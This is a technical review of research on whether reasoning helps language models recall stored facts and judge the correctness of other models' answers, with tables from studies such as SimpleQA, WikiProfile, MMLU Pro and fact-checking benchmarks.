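Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with 10,000. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so these questions weren't simply harder. Extrapolation suggests that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts.

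Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a set of trivia questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, both versions did badly. The first version may never have stored the rare facts, or may have stored them too weakly to recall them from a question alone. Neither group tested whether its models could complete the original sentence, so some facts they counted as missing may have been stored but not recalled. But these models were small or lightly trained by today's standards, and even Gemma 3 27B fails to encode almost a quarter of the facts in WikiProfile, so many of them probably were missing.

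### Newer models and more obscure facts

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer the strongest models, and their successors seem to have stored more facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tracks what models can recall about Hackergame, a hacking contest. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could name 19 challenges from the 2023 contest. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 could name challenges from several consecutive years. Storing more facts takes more parameters, so the paper estimates a model's minimum size from the most obscure facts the model can recall.

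*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on 1,094 questions about long-tail facts for which sources give more than one answer. The three strongest models failed to give any verified answer on only 2.2–2.7% of the questions. Much more often, they gave one documented answer and left out another. Additional reasoning substantially increased the share of questions for which some leading models recalled every answer. Recall also depended heavily on model size. In the Qwen3.5 family, the share of questions with no verified answer fell from 81% for the 2-billion-parameter model to 8.5% for the 397-billion-parameter model.

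Outside such question sets, models are missing many facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested 38 models on scholarly references and found that recall follows an S-shaped curve as model size and the amount of training text on a topic increase. Models at the bottom of the curve fill in a template with invented references, while recall levels off at the top. Larger models begin to recall less cited work, but some topics are always too obscure for them.

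*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports the least encouraging results for thinking. It tested Gemma 4 12B on a very large set of facts. Thinking raised the share of known facts from 10.0% to 11.7% in English and from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic. Even with thinking, 75% of the facts in English and 79% in Arabic remained unknown, and in Arabic these were largely the same facts that were unknown without thinking. The model also wrote about twice as much reasoning about facts it did not know as about facts it did. The paper also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on 150,001 facts at different levels of effort. The highest level used about 20 times as many tokens as the lowest and raised the share of known facts in Arabic by 4.6 percentage points.

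These labels come from the models' answers, so "unknown" may cover some facts that the models have stored but can't recall. Still, the contrast with WikiProfile is large. Thinking adds about 15 points for Gemini 3 Pro on facts from Wikipedia, and about two for Gemma 4 12B on the English bank. In the earlier accuracy formula, k was the share of claims whose facts the judge has stored. It may be close to 1 for a very large judge checking claims about Wikipedia subjects, but is likely to be far lower for a small judge checking claims about obscure subjects.

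### The dispute over simple questions

Many researchers doubt that thinking helps with simple factual questions. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) lists factual question answering among the tasks that often need little or no reasoning, although it cites others for this and doesn't test it. The most direct challenge is *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025), which tested 14 models on factual questions with increasing amounts of thinking and found no consistent gain in accuracy for most of them. One model, o4-mini, wrote more than eight times as much reasoning with almost no change in accuracy. Several models gave more wrong answers as they thought longer, mainly because they attempted questions they had previously declined. For gpt-oss-20b, such questions accounted for 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA,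 a set of short, deliberately hard factual questions.

But these experiments compare some thinking with more thinking, whereas Calderon and colleagues compare thinking with none. Zhao and colleagues also compare thinking with none in an appendix, and the table below shows the SimpleQA results as percentages of all questions. The last two columns, calculated from the others, show the share of attempted questions that each model answered correctly.

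| Model | Correct, without → with thinking | Wrong, without → with thinking | Correct when attempted, without | Correct when attempted, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 → 41.4 | 24.5 → 14.9 | 45% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 → 22.1 | 82.4 → 40.6 | 15% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 → 22.4 | 29.1 → 48.1 | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 → 25.9 | 37.5 → 46.3 | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 → 3.3 | 77.1 → 30.0 | 5% | 10% |
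| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 → 3.4 | 48.6 → 33.1 | 8% | 9% |

GPT-5 answers twice as many questions correctly with thinking as without it and gets fewer wrong, which is hard to explain unless thinking gives it access to more facts. Most of the benefit comes from the first few hundred tokens of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a modest amount of reasoning is enough to retrieve a stored fact. They think the two small Qwen models may lack the facts that SimpleQA tests. Thinking makes these models decline more questions, which reduces their errors without adding any correct answers.

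The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 are less clear. Both give more correct answers with thinking, but they also attempt more questions, and the share of attempted questions they get right hardly changes. From these results alone, thinking may only have made them answer more often. The WikiProfile results suggest otherwise for Gemini 2.5 Flash. WikiProfile's grades leave out refusals, so a model can't improve just by answering more often, but the share of facts counted as known for Gemini 2.5 Flash still rises from 45% to about 65% with thinking.

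Another possible explanation is that the gains come from questions that take several steps. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) supports this view. Qwen3 models did about equally well on single-step questions with and without thinking, but thinking helped them considerably when they had to combine several facts. In *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), however, thinking helped as much with single-step questions as with complex ones. About 90% of the 1,000 questions, taken from a corrected version of SimpleQA, were single-step, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two groups, but the gains on single-step questions are clear.

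Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers score the answers. Gekhman and colleagues mainly use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, with k as high as 100. Thinking nearly doubled this measure for Qwen3-32B in some cases. Success on pass@k is good evidence that the model can reach a fact, but a model that gives the right year once in 100 attempts is of little use as a judge, because the other 99 will usually outvote it. Thinking also improved the accuracy of single answers, though often by less.

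*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved gpt-oss-20b's scores on two sets of factual questions by only 1.1 to 1.3 points. The model was already reasoning without those words, so the gain doesn't measure the full effect of reasoning. The same addition didn't help on mathematics problems, which suggests that models trained to reason about mathematics may not yet reason about facts as well as they could.

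These studies suggest that brief reasoning helps large models trained to reason, including on single-step questions, as long as the model has stored the facts. The evidence is much weaker for small models and for reasoning elicited only by a prompt, and most models gain little from reasoning for longer.

### From answering to judging

WikiProfile probably makes storage look more complete than it is for many of the claims a reward model has to check. The researchers chose facts that models were likely to have encoded so that they could test small models too, and even the rare facts are about subjects with their own Wikipedia page. A policy can just as easily invent details about a local official or a minor chemist without one. The facts are also all single-step, which helps isolate recall but leaves out claims that mix recall with inference.

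The models also had to produce the answers themselves, and a gain in recall doesn't raise accuracy in judging by the same amount. As a rough illustration, suppose a judge gives the right verdict whenever it can recall the fact and otherwise guesses, with a 50% chance of being right. GPT-5 recalls about 65% of its encoded facts without thinking and 87% with thinking, so its accuracy in judging claims about those facts would rise from about 82% to 94%. The 23-point gain in recall would add only 11 points of accuracy because guessing would already have given the right verdict half the time. On the same assumption, Gemma 4 12B's 1.7-point gain in recall in English would add less than one point.

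## How thinking retrieves a fact and how it produces a false one

Thinking could improve recall in two ways. Writing any text gives a model more computation before it answers, and writing about related facts may make the right one easier to produce. Gekhman and colleagues designed experiments to separate these effects, and also examined what happens when some of the related facts are false. As in the last section, the models answered questions rather than judging other answers.

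The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all run with thinking on or off. The weights are the same in both modes, so each model has the same facts stored. The questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, the corrected version of SimpleQA, and from EntityQuestions, which fills templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" They used 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions and kept only four templates, all with answers that are hard to guess. A person's profession would have been too easy to guess, because there are few common professions.

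### What pass@k measures

For a single question, let p be the chance that one sampled answer is correct. The chance that at least one of k answers is correct is then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a model's score is the average over all questions. Since p is unknown, researchers draw n answers (100 here), count the c correct ones and calculate 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n include no correct one.

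Two invented questions show why a large k is informative. Suppose thinking raises p from 2% to 20% on the first question and from 0.01% to 2% on the second. The accuracy of single answers rises by 18 points on the first and by only 2 on the second. But pass@100 rises more on the second question, from 1% to 87%, than on the first, where it goes from 87% to almost 100%. Thinking made the model more reliable on the first fact, which it could already reach, and gave it access to the second, which was practically out of reach before.

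Thinking helps more at high k, which suggests that many facts are of the second kind. Gekhman and colleagues summarize the benefit by averaging the relative improvement, with more weight on larger k. By this measure, the weakest model, Qwen3-32B, benefited most. This is consistent with the small gains of small models in the last section, because a relative measure makes any gain from a low starting point look large.

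A model can also raise its pass@k by making more varied guesses. Calderon and colleagues tested this explanation on their own data and ruled it out as the main reason thinking helps models trained to think. A pass@k of zero also doesn't prove that a model can't retrieve a fact. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) collected questions whose correct answer never appeared in 128 samples. After further training on other facts, the models answered 6–13% of these questions correctly.

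For a judge that answers only "Yes" or "No", the accuracy of single answers is a better guide than whether any of ten attempts is right, because a coin toss would be right at least once 99.9% of the time.

### Extra computation

To test the effect of computation alone, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer the question after this filler. The accuracy of single answers was 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, compared with 20.6% without thinking, and 55.4% on EntityQuestions, compared with 45.7%.

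The researchers tested whether the model works better in thinking mode only because it saw more examples of that mode in training. They compared the long filler with a single "Let me think.", which switches the mode on but adds hardly any text. The long filler did consistently better, so length matters by itself.

In one example, the model was asked when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington. Without thinking, it answered 2019. With thinking, it gave the correct year, 2018, although its chain of thought only restated the question and planned a web search it could not run. The model also answered 2018 with the long filler, but it answered incorrectly with the single sentence. A single example could be luck, but the averages show the same pattern.

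The researchers fixed the filler in advance, so the model can't write down a result and build on it. The filler therefore adds parallel computation but no extra sequential steps. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found a similar effect in DeepSeek V3. Filler raised its accuracy from 54% to 72% on questions that require recalling one fact and doing a sum, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93.

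On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then shrank steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Filler of any length scored lower than real thinking on pass@k.

On single answers, however, filler came close to real thinking. Real thinking scored 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions, measured on slightly fewer questions (975 and 961), so filler accounts for well over half of the gain. The content of the chain seems to matter most when the model has many attempts. A judge usually makes one attempt or averages a few dozen, so its verdicts might improve for reasons largely unrelated to the rationale it writes.

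### Related facts as cues

Gekhman and colleagues found few logical derivations in the chains of thought. The model mostly listed candidate answers, described searches or recalled facts about the subject. The researchers suspected that the recalled facts act as cues, much as thinking of one concept helps people remember related ones, and they call this factual priming.

To test this, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the facts from each chain. They then removed facts that only repeated the question and statements that presented either the correct answer or the model's own answer as the answer to the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the remaining facts in its prompt and answered without thinking. As a control, it received a text of similar length that repeated one sentence: "There is no factual information in the context." The model did clearly better with the real facts than with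 the control text, and the facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from thinking. In another version, the list of facts replaced the chain of thought. On EntityQuestions, this worked as well as full thinking and used far fewer tokens.

In one example, the researchers asked the model for the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it answered "Jitari Malla". With thinking, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then removed the statement about the tenth king from the list and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. It again answered correctly. Given the empty text instead, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king.

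This example works partly by elimination, since a list of the first nine kings rules out nine wrong answers. Questions about a book's author or a person's spouse seldom offer such a sequence. The filter also allowed mentions of the correct answer in other contexts, which could have served as hints. When the researchers removed every mention of the answer, the benefit shrank but remained considerable.

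### False facts in the chain

A model can make up the related facts too. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 100 chains for each question and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, now with a search engine, check every extracted fact separately. They excluded chains that stated no facts and chains with facts that the search couldn't confirm or refute. The table shows how often the remaining chains ended in a correct answer.

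| Questions | All stated facts correct | At least one false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These gaps exaggerate the harm, because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. A model that has learned little about an obscure inventor will tend to make up details about her and also answer with the wrong year. The checker may widen the gaps further, because it was instructed to call a fact incorrect if it found no evidence either way, so some true but obscure facts count as false. The researchers checked 20 of its labels by hand and found no mistakes, but a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of 10%.

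They therefore also compared chains for the same question, using only questions with at least ten chains of each kind and with both successes and failures among them. They plotted each question as a point, with the success rate of the chains with only correct facts on the horizontal axis and that of the chains with a false fact on the vertical axis. If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

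Part of that shortfall may be a statistical artefact. A success rate based on ten chains is noisy, and noise on the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line. If every question had only ten chains with correct facts, and the true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, an ordinary regression would give a slope of about 0.83 even if there were no effect. With 40 such chains per question, the slope would be about 0.95.

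Another result gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Picking at random among chains that state facts gave 30.2% accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified and 58.4% on EntityQuestions. Picking only among chains whose facts were all correct gave 31.3% and 59.8%. This comparison also keeps the questions the same, and accuracy differs by only 1.1 and 1.4 points. The gap between chains with and without factual errors must be larger, because the first group includes many chains without errors, but it is probably much smaller than the 15 and 39 points in the table.

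Even a perfect comparison within questions would not prove that false facts cause wrong answers. The model may have already been heading for a wrong answer and written false facts to fit it, or an unlucky early token may have led to both. To test this, researchers would have to replace a true fact in a chain with a false one and have the model answer again. Gekhman and colleagues replaced chains with filler and with lists of recalled facts, but did not insert false facts.

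False facts do build up around a guess in individual chains. Zhao and colleagues describe a question about when a researcher received an honour, which gpt-oss-20b declined to answer at low effort. At high effort, it suggested 2005 as possible, wrote about checking the man's CV and an online list of award holders, neither of which it could open, and ended up "fairly sure" of the wrong year. Across a sample of wrong answers, the answer first appeared 46% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. The high-effort chains had more than eight times as many tokens, so the wrong answer came later in absolute terms, but it was also followed by more text, in which the model often repeated the answer and added made-up support.

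*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* contains an even clearer example. Asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, which is by Rudyard Kipling, the same model first suggested Rabindranath Tagore and then an "Abdul Hamid". It announced a check but only repeated the claim with a date added, stating that Abdul Hamid had published the book in 1883. It then wrote "Yes" and gave that name as its answer.

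Thinking can lead a model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have got right. The five profiles in the last section don't show how often this happens, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) counted such cases for Qwen3 models on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*. The first two columns of figures are percentages of all questions, and the last is calculated from their results.

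| Model size (parameters) | Wrong without thinking, right with it | Right without thinking, wrong with it | Share of initially right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.3 | 5.4 | 22% |
| 4 billion | 12.2 | 5.8 | 15% |
| 8 billion | 11.7 | 7.5 | 14% |
| 14 billion | 10.5 | 6.8 | 11% |
| 32 billion | 10.2 | 6.3 | 10% |

Thinking helps on balance at every size, but for the 8-billion-parameter model it makes nearly two right answers wrong for every three wrong answers it makes right. In one example, the model without thinking correctly named Australia as the country that administers Christmas Island. With thinking, it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom. Because the models sample their answers, some changes in both directions are due to chance and would also appear between two runs in the same mode.

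### The same process in a judge

None of these studies tested a judge, so this example is an inference. Suppose a policy names Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah as the tenth king of Nepal. A judge that lists the kings in order may find him in seventh place and reject the answer. If it lists three invented kings before him, he moves to tenth place and the judge accepts the false answer. Both rationales would contain a tidy list and a conclusion that follows from it.

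The judge can't reliably tell which of the two has happened unless something outside it checks the list. If it rechecks the list itself, it relies on the same weights that produced the invented kings, and may do no better than the model that "checked" Abdul Hamid. Signs of doubt might offer some warning, since Wang and colleagues found phrases such as "Hmm, not sure" in many of the chains that turned a right answer into a wrong one. But a model can also waver before reaching a correct answer. In another chain from the paper with the Kipling example, a model placed a Mexican dam in Venezuela, Vietnam and Colombia before settling on Mexico.

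Averaging over several reasoning chains, as *Generative Verifiers* does, should remove invented facts that differ from one chain to the next, but it can't remove those that the model's weights make likely. When Yang and colleagues took the most common of 32 answers that a model gave without thinking, accuracy rose only marginally, because the most common answer was often wrong.

### Training models to recall better

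Melody Ma and John Hewitt, who wrote the paper with the Kipling example, used reinforcement learning on TriviaQA to train gpt-oss-20b to reason better about facts. The model earned one point for an answer that exactly matched the reference and half a point for one that contained it. They did not score its chain of thought. Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. The gains were smaller on questions from other sources. Accuracy rose from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA, where the gain was not statistically significant.

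After training, the chains of thought were only slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, and Ma and Hewitt concede that the new chains don't look better reasoned. Often the trained model produces the right answer sooner. For *Plain Tales from the Hills*, for example, its whole chain of thought was Kipling's name.

The chain may not be necessary. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models that answered without thinking, and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions and from 64% to 70% on TriviaQA. Prompting the untrained models to think step by step helped less and did not always help. After training, one or two samples were about as likely to include the right answer as 16 or 32 had been before. With 256 samples, most of the difference disappeared, which suggests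 that training mainly made the models more likely to produce facts they could already produce occasionally. Training barely helped on SimpleQA, where the models were rarely right to begin with.

*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) separates access from knowledge in another way, using prompts that tell a model how to work through a hierarchy of facts. Such a prompt supplies no facts, so if it closes a gap between two models, the weaker one must have had the knowledge already. So if a reward model judges better with thinking than without it, this may be partly because it has had little training in recalling facts directly.

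Researchers have also tried to train both parts of the process that Gekhman and colleagues describe, encouraging useful cues and discouraging harmful chains. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write down linking facts, rewarding it when a second, unchanged model used them to answer correctly. On questions that combine several facts, with no documents supplied, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 30.0%. The untrained model also wrote linking facts first, so the gain came from learning to write better ones.

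Wang and colleagues trained a model to avoid harmful chains. For each training question, the model gave six answers with thinking and two without, and training favoured answers that scored above the average of all eight. When the direct answers were right and the chains led to wrong ones, training discouraged those chains, which can't happen when chains are compared only with each other. Average accuracy on six sets of questions rose from 22.8% to 25.5% for Qwen3-4B. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions, with thinking only, reached 23.3%. The method depended on choosing questions where the two modes gave clearly different results, and random questions produced almost no gain.

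These results cast doubt on the worry that training a model to reason must make it less factual. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 58 sources and found no comparison under matched conditions that established such a trade-off.

All of these training experiments based the reward on comparing an answer with a known correct one. Developers could train a judge similarly on claims that people have already labelled true or false, but the reward would be less informative. A model that invents an author will almost never name Rudyard Kipling by chance, whereas a judge that invents its evidence will still be right about half the time on a balanced set of claims. When the verdict is right, training would reinforce the invented evidence too. Gekhman and colleagues suggest rewarding reasoning chains for stating correct facts, which would avoid this problem,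 but only if someone or something looks those facts up.

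## Recognising a false claim compared with answering the question

A judge only has to decide whether somebody else's answer is right, not produce one itself, and people can often do this for facts they can't recall. Someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still know that it isn't Sydney. If language models are similar, a judge can do better than its recall suggests. The multiple-choice results from WikiProfile suggest that they are, since models often picked out names they couldn't produce unaided.

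### What the proposed answer adds

The proposed answer gives the judge an extra cue, so partial knowledge helps more in judging than in answering. Suppose that 20 towns are plausible birthplaces for the minor chemist, and that the judge has narrowed them down to four, all equally likely. Asked for the birthplace, it will be right 25% of the time. As a judge, it can accept those four towns and reject the other 16. It never rejects the true birthplace, and if policies name each of the 19 wrong towns equally often, it accepts three wrong answers in 19, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 92%.

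But a policy rarely picks a town at random. If it was trained on much the same text as the judge, it may have the same four candidates and output one of them. The judge then can't tell the true town from the other three, and its balanced accuracy drops to 50%, whichever of the four it accepts. A plausible wrong answer is also a cue, like "1958" in the Toyota example. Thinking helps only if it rules out some of the candidates.

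### Judges that got the question wrong themselves

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, had 11 models answer questions and also judge answers to the same questions from three other, mostly weaker models. Each of the 11 wrote a chain of thought for both jobs. The researchers used 21 tasks with 100 questions each. The largest set, MMLU Pro, had multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects and gave 4,200 answers to judge.

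They then sorted the verdicts by whether the judge had answered the question correctly and whether the proposed answer was correct. The table shows the results for five of the judges on MMLU Pro. Each pair of figures gives the percentage of correct answers the judge accepted and the percentage of false answers it rejected.

| Judge | Judge's own answer right | Balanced accuracy | Judge's own answer wrong | Balanced accuracy |
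|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 96 / 60 | 78.0% | 74 / 31 | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95 / 75 | 85.0% | 60 / 51 | 55.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 97 / 61 | 79.0% | 85 / 30 | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 95 / 65 | 80.0% | 71 / 44 | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90 / 46 | 68.0% | 73 / 41 | 57.0% |

Across all 11 judges, balanced accuracy averages 78% on questions the judge answered correctly and 56% on questions it got wrong. So judges that can't answer a question do slightly better than chance, but far worse than the judge with a shortlist, which scores 92%.

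When Llama 3.1 405B had got a question wrong, it accepted 74% of the correct answers and 69% of the false ones. It seems to accept most of what it reads. If it had worked out its own answer again and compared, it would have rejected most of the correct answers, because they differed from its own. All 11 judges overestimated the share of correct answers, by 11 to 22 percentage points on average.

Lin and colleagues instead conclude from their data that judging is largely independent of answering. They first looked at F1, a score that combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 of 89% on MMLU Pro questions it could answer and 33% on the rest. The researchers rightly doubted that this gap showed a large effect of knowledge, because questions that the judge gets wrong tend to be hard for the other models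 too. Fewer of the proposed answers to those questions are correct, which alone lowers F1. A judge that accepts every answer has an F1 of 89% if 80% of the answers are correct, and 33% if 20% are.

The researchers therefore calculated the question-level correlation between answering correctly and judging correctly, controlling for whether the proposed answer was right. Of the 33 correlations, one for each of 11 judges on each of three representative datasets, 25 were below 0.3 and none was above 0.5, which they describe as weak to moderate.

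However, correlations between two yes-or-no outcomes are often small even when the difference matters a lot. On false answers, Llama 3.1 405B gave the right verdict 60% of the time if it had answered the question correctly and 31% if it hadn't. For a judge that answers half the questions correctly, this near-doubling amounts to a correlation of only 0.29. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of 0.28 for this judge on MMLU Pro, across true and false answers. Their correlations do show that a judge can know the answer and still often give the wrong verdict. Even the judges in the left half of the table passed 25–54% of the false answers.

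Many MMLU Pro questions require calculation, so these figures don't measure recall alone. Because every judge wrote a chain of thought, the experiment also can't show whether thinking narrowed or widened the gap.

### Giving the judge an answer to compare with

Questions that a judge gets wrong may be harder to judge for reasons unrelated to what it knows. One test is to give the judge the correct answer and see whether the difficulty disappears. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *No Free Labels* on 160 finance questions that professionals had written from scratch and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. One question is how an international accounting standard treats short leases and leases of low-value assets. The next is how a two-year telephone lease with given payments affects the year's accounts, which requires the rule and some arithmetic.

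Six models answered all the questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers, marking an answer wrong if any part of it was. Five of the models then served as judges. They could write a chain of thought, and each verdict was the majority of five attempts. The researchers measured agreement with the human graders by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Each cell below shows kappa for questions the judge had answered correctly, then, after the slash, for those it had got wrong. The margins of error range from about 0.05 to 0.14.

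| Judge | No reference | Judge's own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 / 0.16 | 0.52 / 0.13 | 0.59 / 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.23 | 0.73 / 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.02 | 0.67 / 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 / 0.08 | 0.37 / 0.21 | 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 / 0.18 | 0.29 / 0.14 | 0.43 / 0.65 |

Without a reference, no judge scored above 0.18 on questions it couldn't answer. With a correct reference, the judges scored 0.56 to 0.81 on the same questions. They could evidently judge these questions once they had the missing information, which may have been the answer or the steps leading to it, since the references contained full explanations.

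Judges agreed with people more when they had two answers to compare, one correct and one false, but they still did worse on questions they couldn't answer themselves. GPT-4o scored 0.78 on the pairs it could have answered and 0.30 on the others. In these comparisons, using its own answer as a reference helped every judge on questions it could answer but none on questions it couldn't. Lin and colleagues similarly found that, on MMLU Pro, judging against its own answer raised a judge's F1 only if the judge answered more than about half of the questions correctly. They warn that this threshold will differ between datasets.

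A judge often begins its chain of thought by working out its own answer. If that answer is right, the judge can check the policy's answer against it, but if it is wrong, the judge may reject a correct answer or pass a false one that contains the same mistake. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were more likely to pass false answers they had written themselves than false answers from other models. The difference was especially large when the judges had no reference answer or only one they had written themselves.

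A wrong reference can be worse than no reference. The researchers edited the human-written references so that each led to a wrong final answer, then tested them on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Average agreement for the five judges was 0.69 with the correct reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the edited one. The judges mostly erred by rejecting correct answers. References that GPT-4o wrote and people checked did nearly as well as human-written ones, at 0.61, so whether a reference is correct seems to matter more than who wrote it. Model-written references do need checking, because 15 of the 40 that GPT-4 wrote for the older benchmark had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

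Judges don't always follow the reference they receive. Krumdick and colleagues found that a few judges disregarded a wrong reference and graded the answer correctly. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studied such conflicts by replacing the correct name in a reference with a wrong one. A broad set of judges then graded much less reliably, because they tended to rely on their own knowledge instead of the reference.

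A judge can also improve when given the relevant knowledge but not the answer. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), balanced accuracy on the same 500 pairs was 64.5% with nothing supplied, 85.2% with the knowledge and 91.9% with a reference answer. Part of the reference answer's advantage is mechanical, because a correct response repeats it.

### Checking single claims from memory

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 methods for checking claims that have no question attached, using nine datasets and three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini). Some of the claims come from templates ("The city of Zürich is in Switzerland"), some were written by language models, and some are real-world statements that human fact-checkers had assessed, including statements in 25 languages. The table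 gives the average ROC-AUC over the nine datasets, with GPT-4.1 as a much larger model for comparison.

| Method | Average ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Sequence probability, small models | 68.8% |
| Written verdict after a chain of thought, small models | 72.0% |
| INTRA, small models | 73.3% |
| Written verdict with search results, small models | 77.5% |
| Written verdict without search, GPT-4.1 | 84.0% |

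Sequence probability is the chance that the model would generate the claim word for word. It requires no training and no generated text, but it is also lower for true claims that contain rare names or unusual wording. For the written verdict, the model receives ten examples, gives a reason in one or two sentences and ends with "TRUE" or "FALSE".

INTRA is a detector that Vazhentsev and colleagues trained to read a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. It handles a claim in three steps. In each layer l, it first combines the activations h of all the tokens into one list, giving more weight to tokens that training has shown to be informative:

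h_l = the sum over tokens i of α_(l,i) × h_(l,i)

The weights α add up to 1. A simple classifier then turns each layer's list into a probability that the claim is true:

p_l = σ(W · h_l)

Here W is a set of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Finally, INTRA puts the probabilities from the middle layers (11 to 22 in Llama) on a common scale, written q, and adds them up with learned weights β and a constant b:

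score = the sum over middle layers l of β_l × q(p_l) + b

The model writes nothing, and the whole check takes about 56 milliseconds, compared with 250 for a written verdict and 950 for one with search.

INTRA's lead over written verdicts is less solid than the averages suggest. The researchers trained it on claims made from PopQA, the set of questions about popular and obscure subjects, which is also one of the nine test sets. The training and test claims use different subjects and question templates, but they are still of the same kind. Without PopQA, written verdicts average 72.6% over the three models and INTRA averages 71.7%. INTRA stays ahead for Llama but falls behind for the other two models. The comparison may also be unfair to written verdicts. If the researchers scored only the words "TRUE" and "FALSE", all the claims a model called true would tie, whereas INTRA can rank them.

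The methods perform differently on obscure subjects. Vazhentsev and colleagues divided the PopQA claims into five groups by the popularity of their subjects. INTRA did best in every group, though it was again tested on the kind of claim it had trained on. Sequence probability failed on the least popular subjects and improved as popularity rose. Written verdicts were strongest for the least popular group, and their advantage shrank for better-known subjects.

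The study did not test written verdicts without a chain of thought, so it is unclear whether the chain of thought explains this result or the 3.2 points by which written verdicts beat sequence probability overall. The two methods also differ in other ways. Sequence probability measures how likely the text is, while the written method asks whether the text is true and supplies ten examples. Either the question or the examples could explain the gain. Isolating the effect of reasoning would require keeping both and removing only the explanation. The explanations are also only one or two sentences long, which makes them a poor test of long deliberation.

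The benefit of search is uneven too. Llama improved only on the two sets of claims that human fact-checkers had assessed. Its ROC-AUC rose from 62.9% to 74.4% on the English set and from 51.9% to 73.3% on the multilingual one, while the other seven sets stayed level or lost up to 2.8 points. Some of the low multilingual score reflects refusals, because up to 58% of non-English inputs produced a refusal instead of a written verdict. Ministral and Phi also gained 12 and 15 points on PopQA. On average, GPT-4.1 without search beat the small models with search, which fits the earlier evidence that larger models store far more facts.

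### Knowledge that a model does not express

INTRA works only because the activations carry information about truth. They may carry more than the model can put into words. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested this with roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, books' authors, products' manufacturers and musicians' record labels. They measured knowledge of a fact by pairing each correct answer to the question with each wrong one and counting how often a scoring method ranked the correct answer higher.

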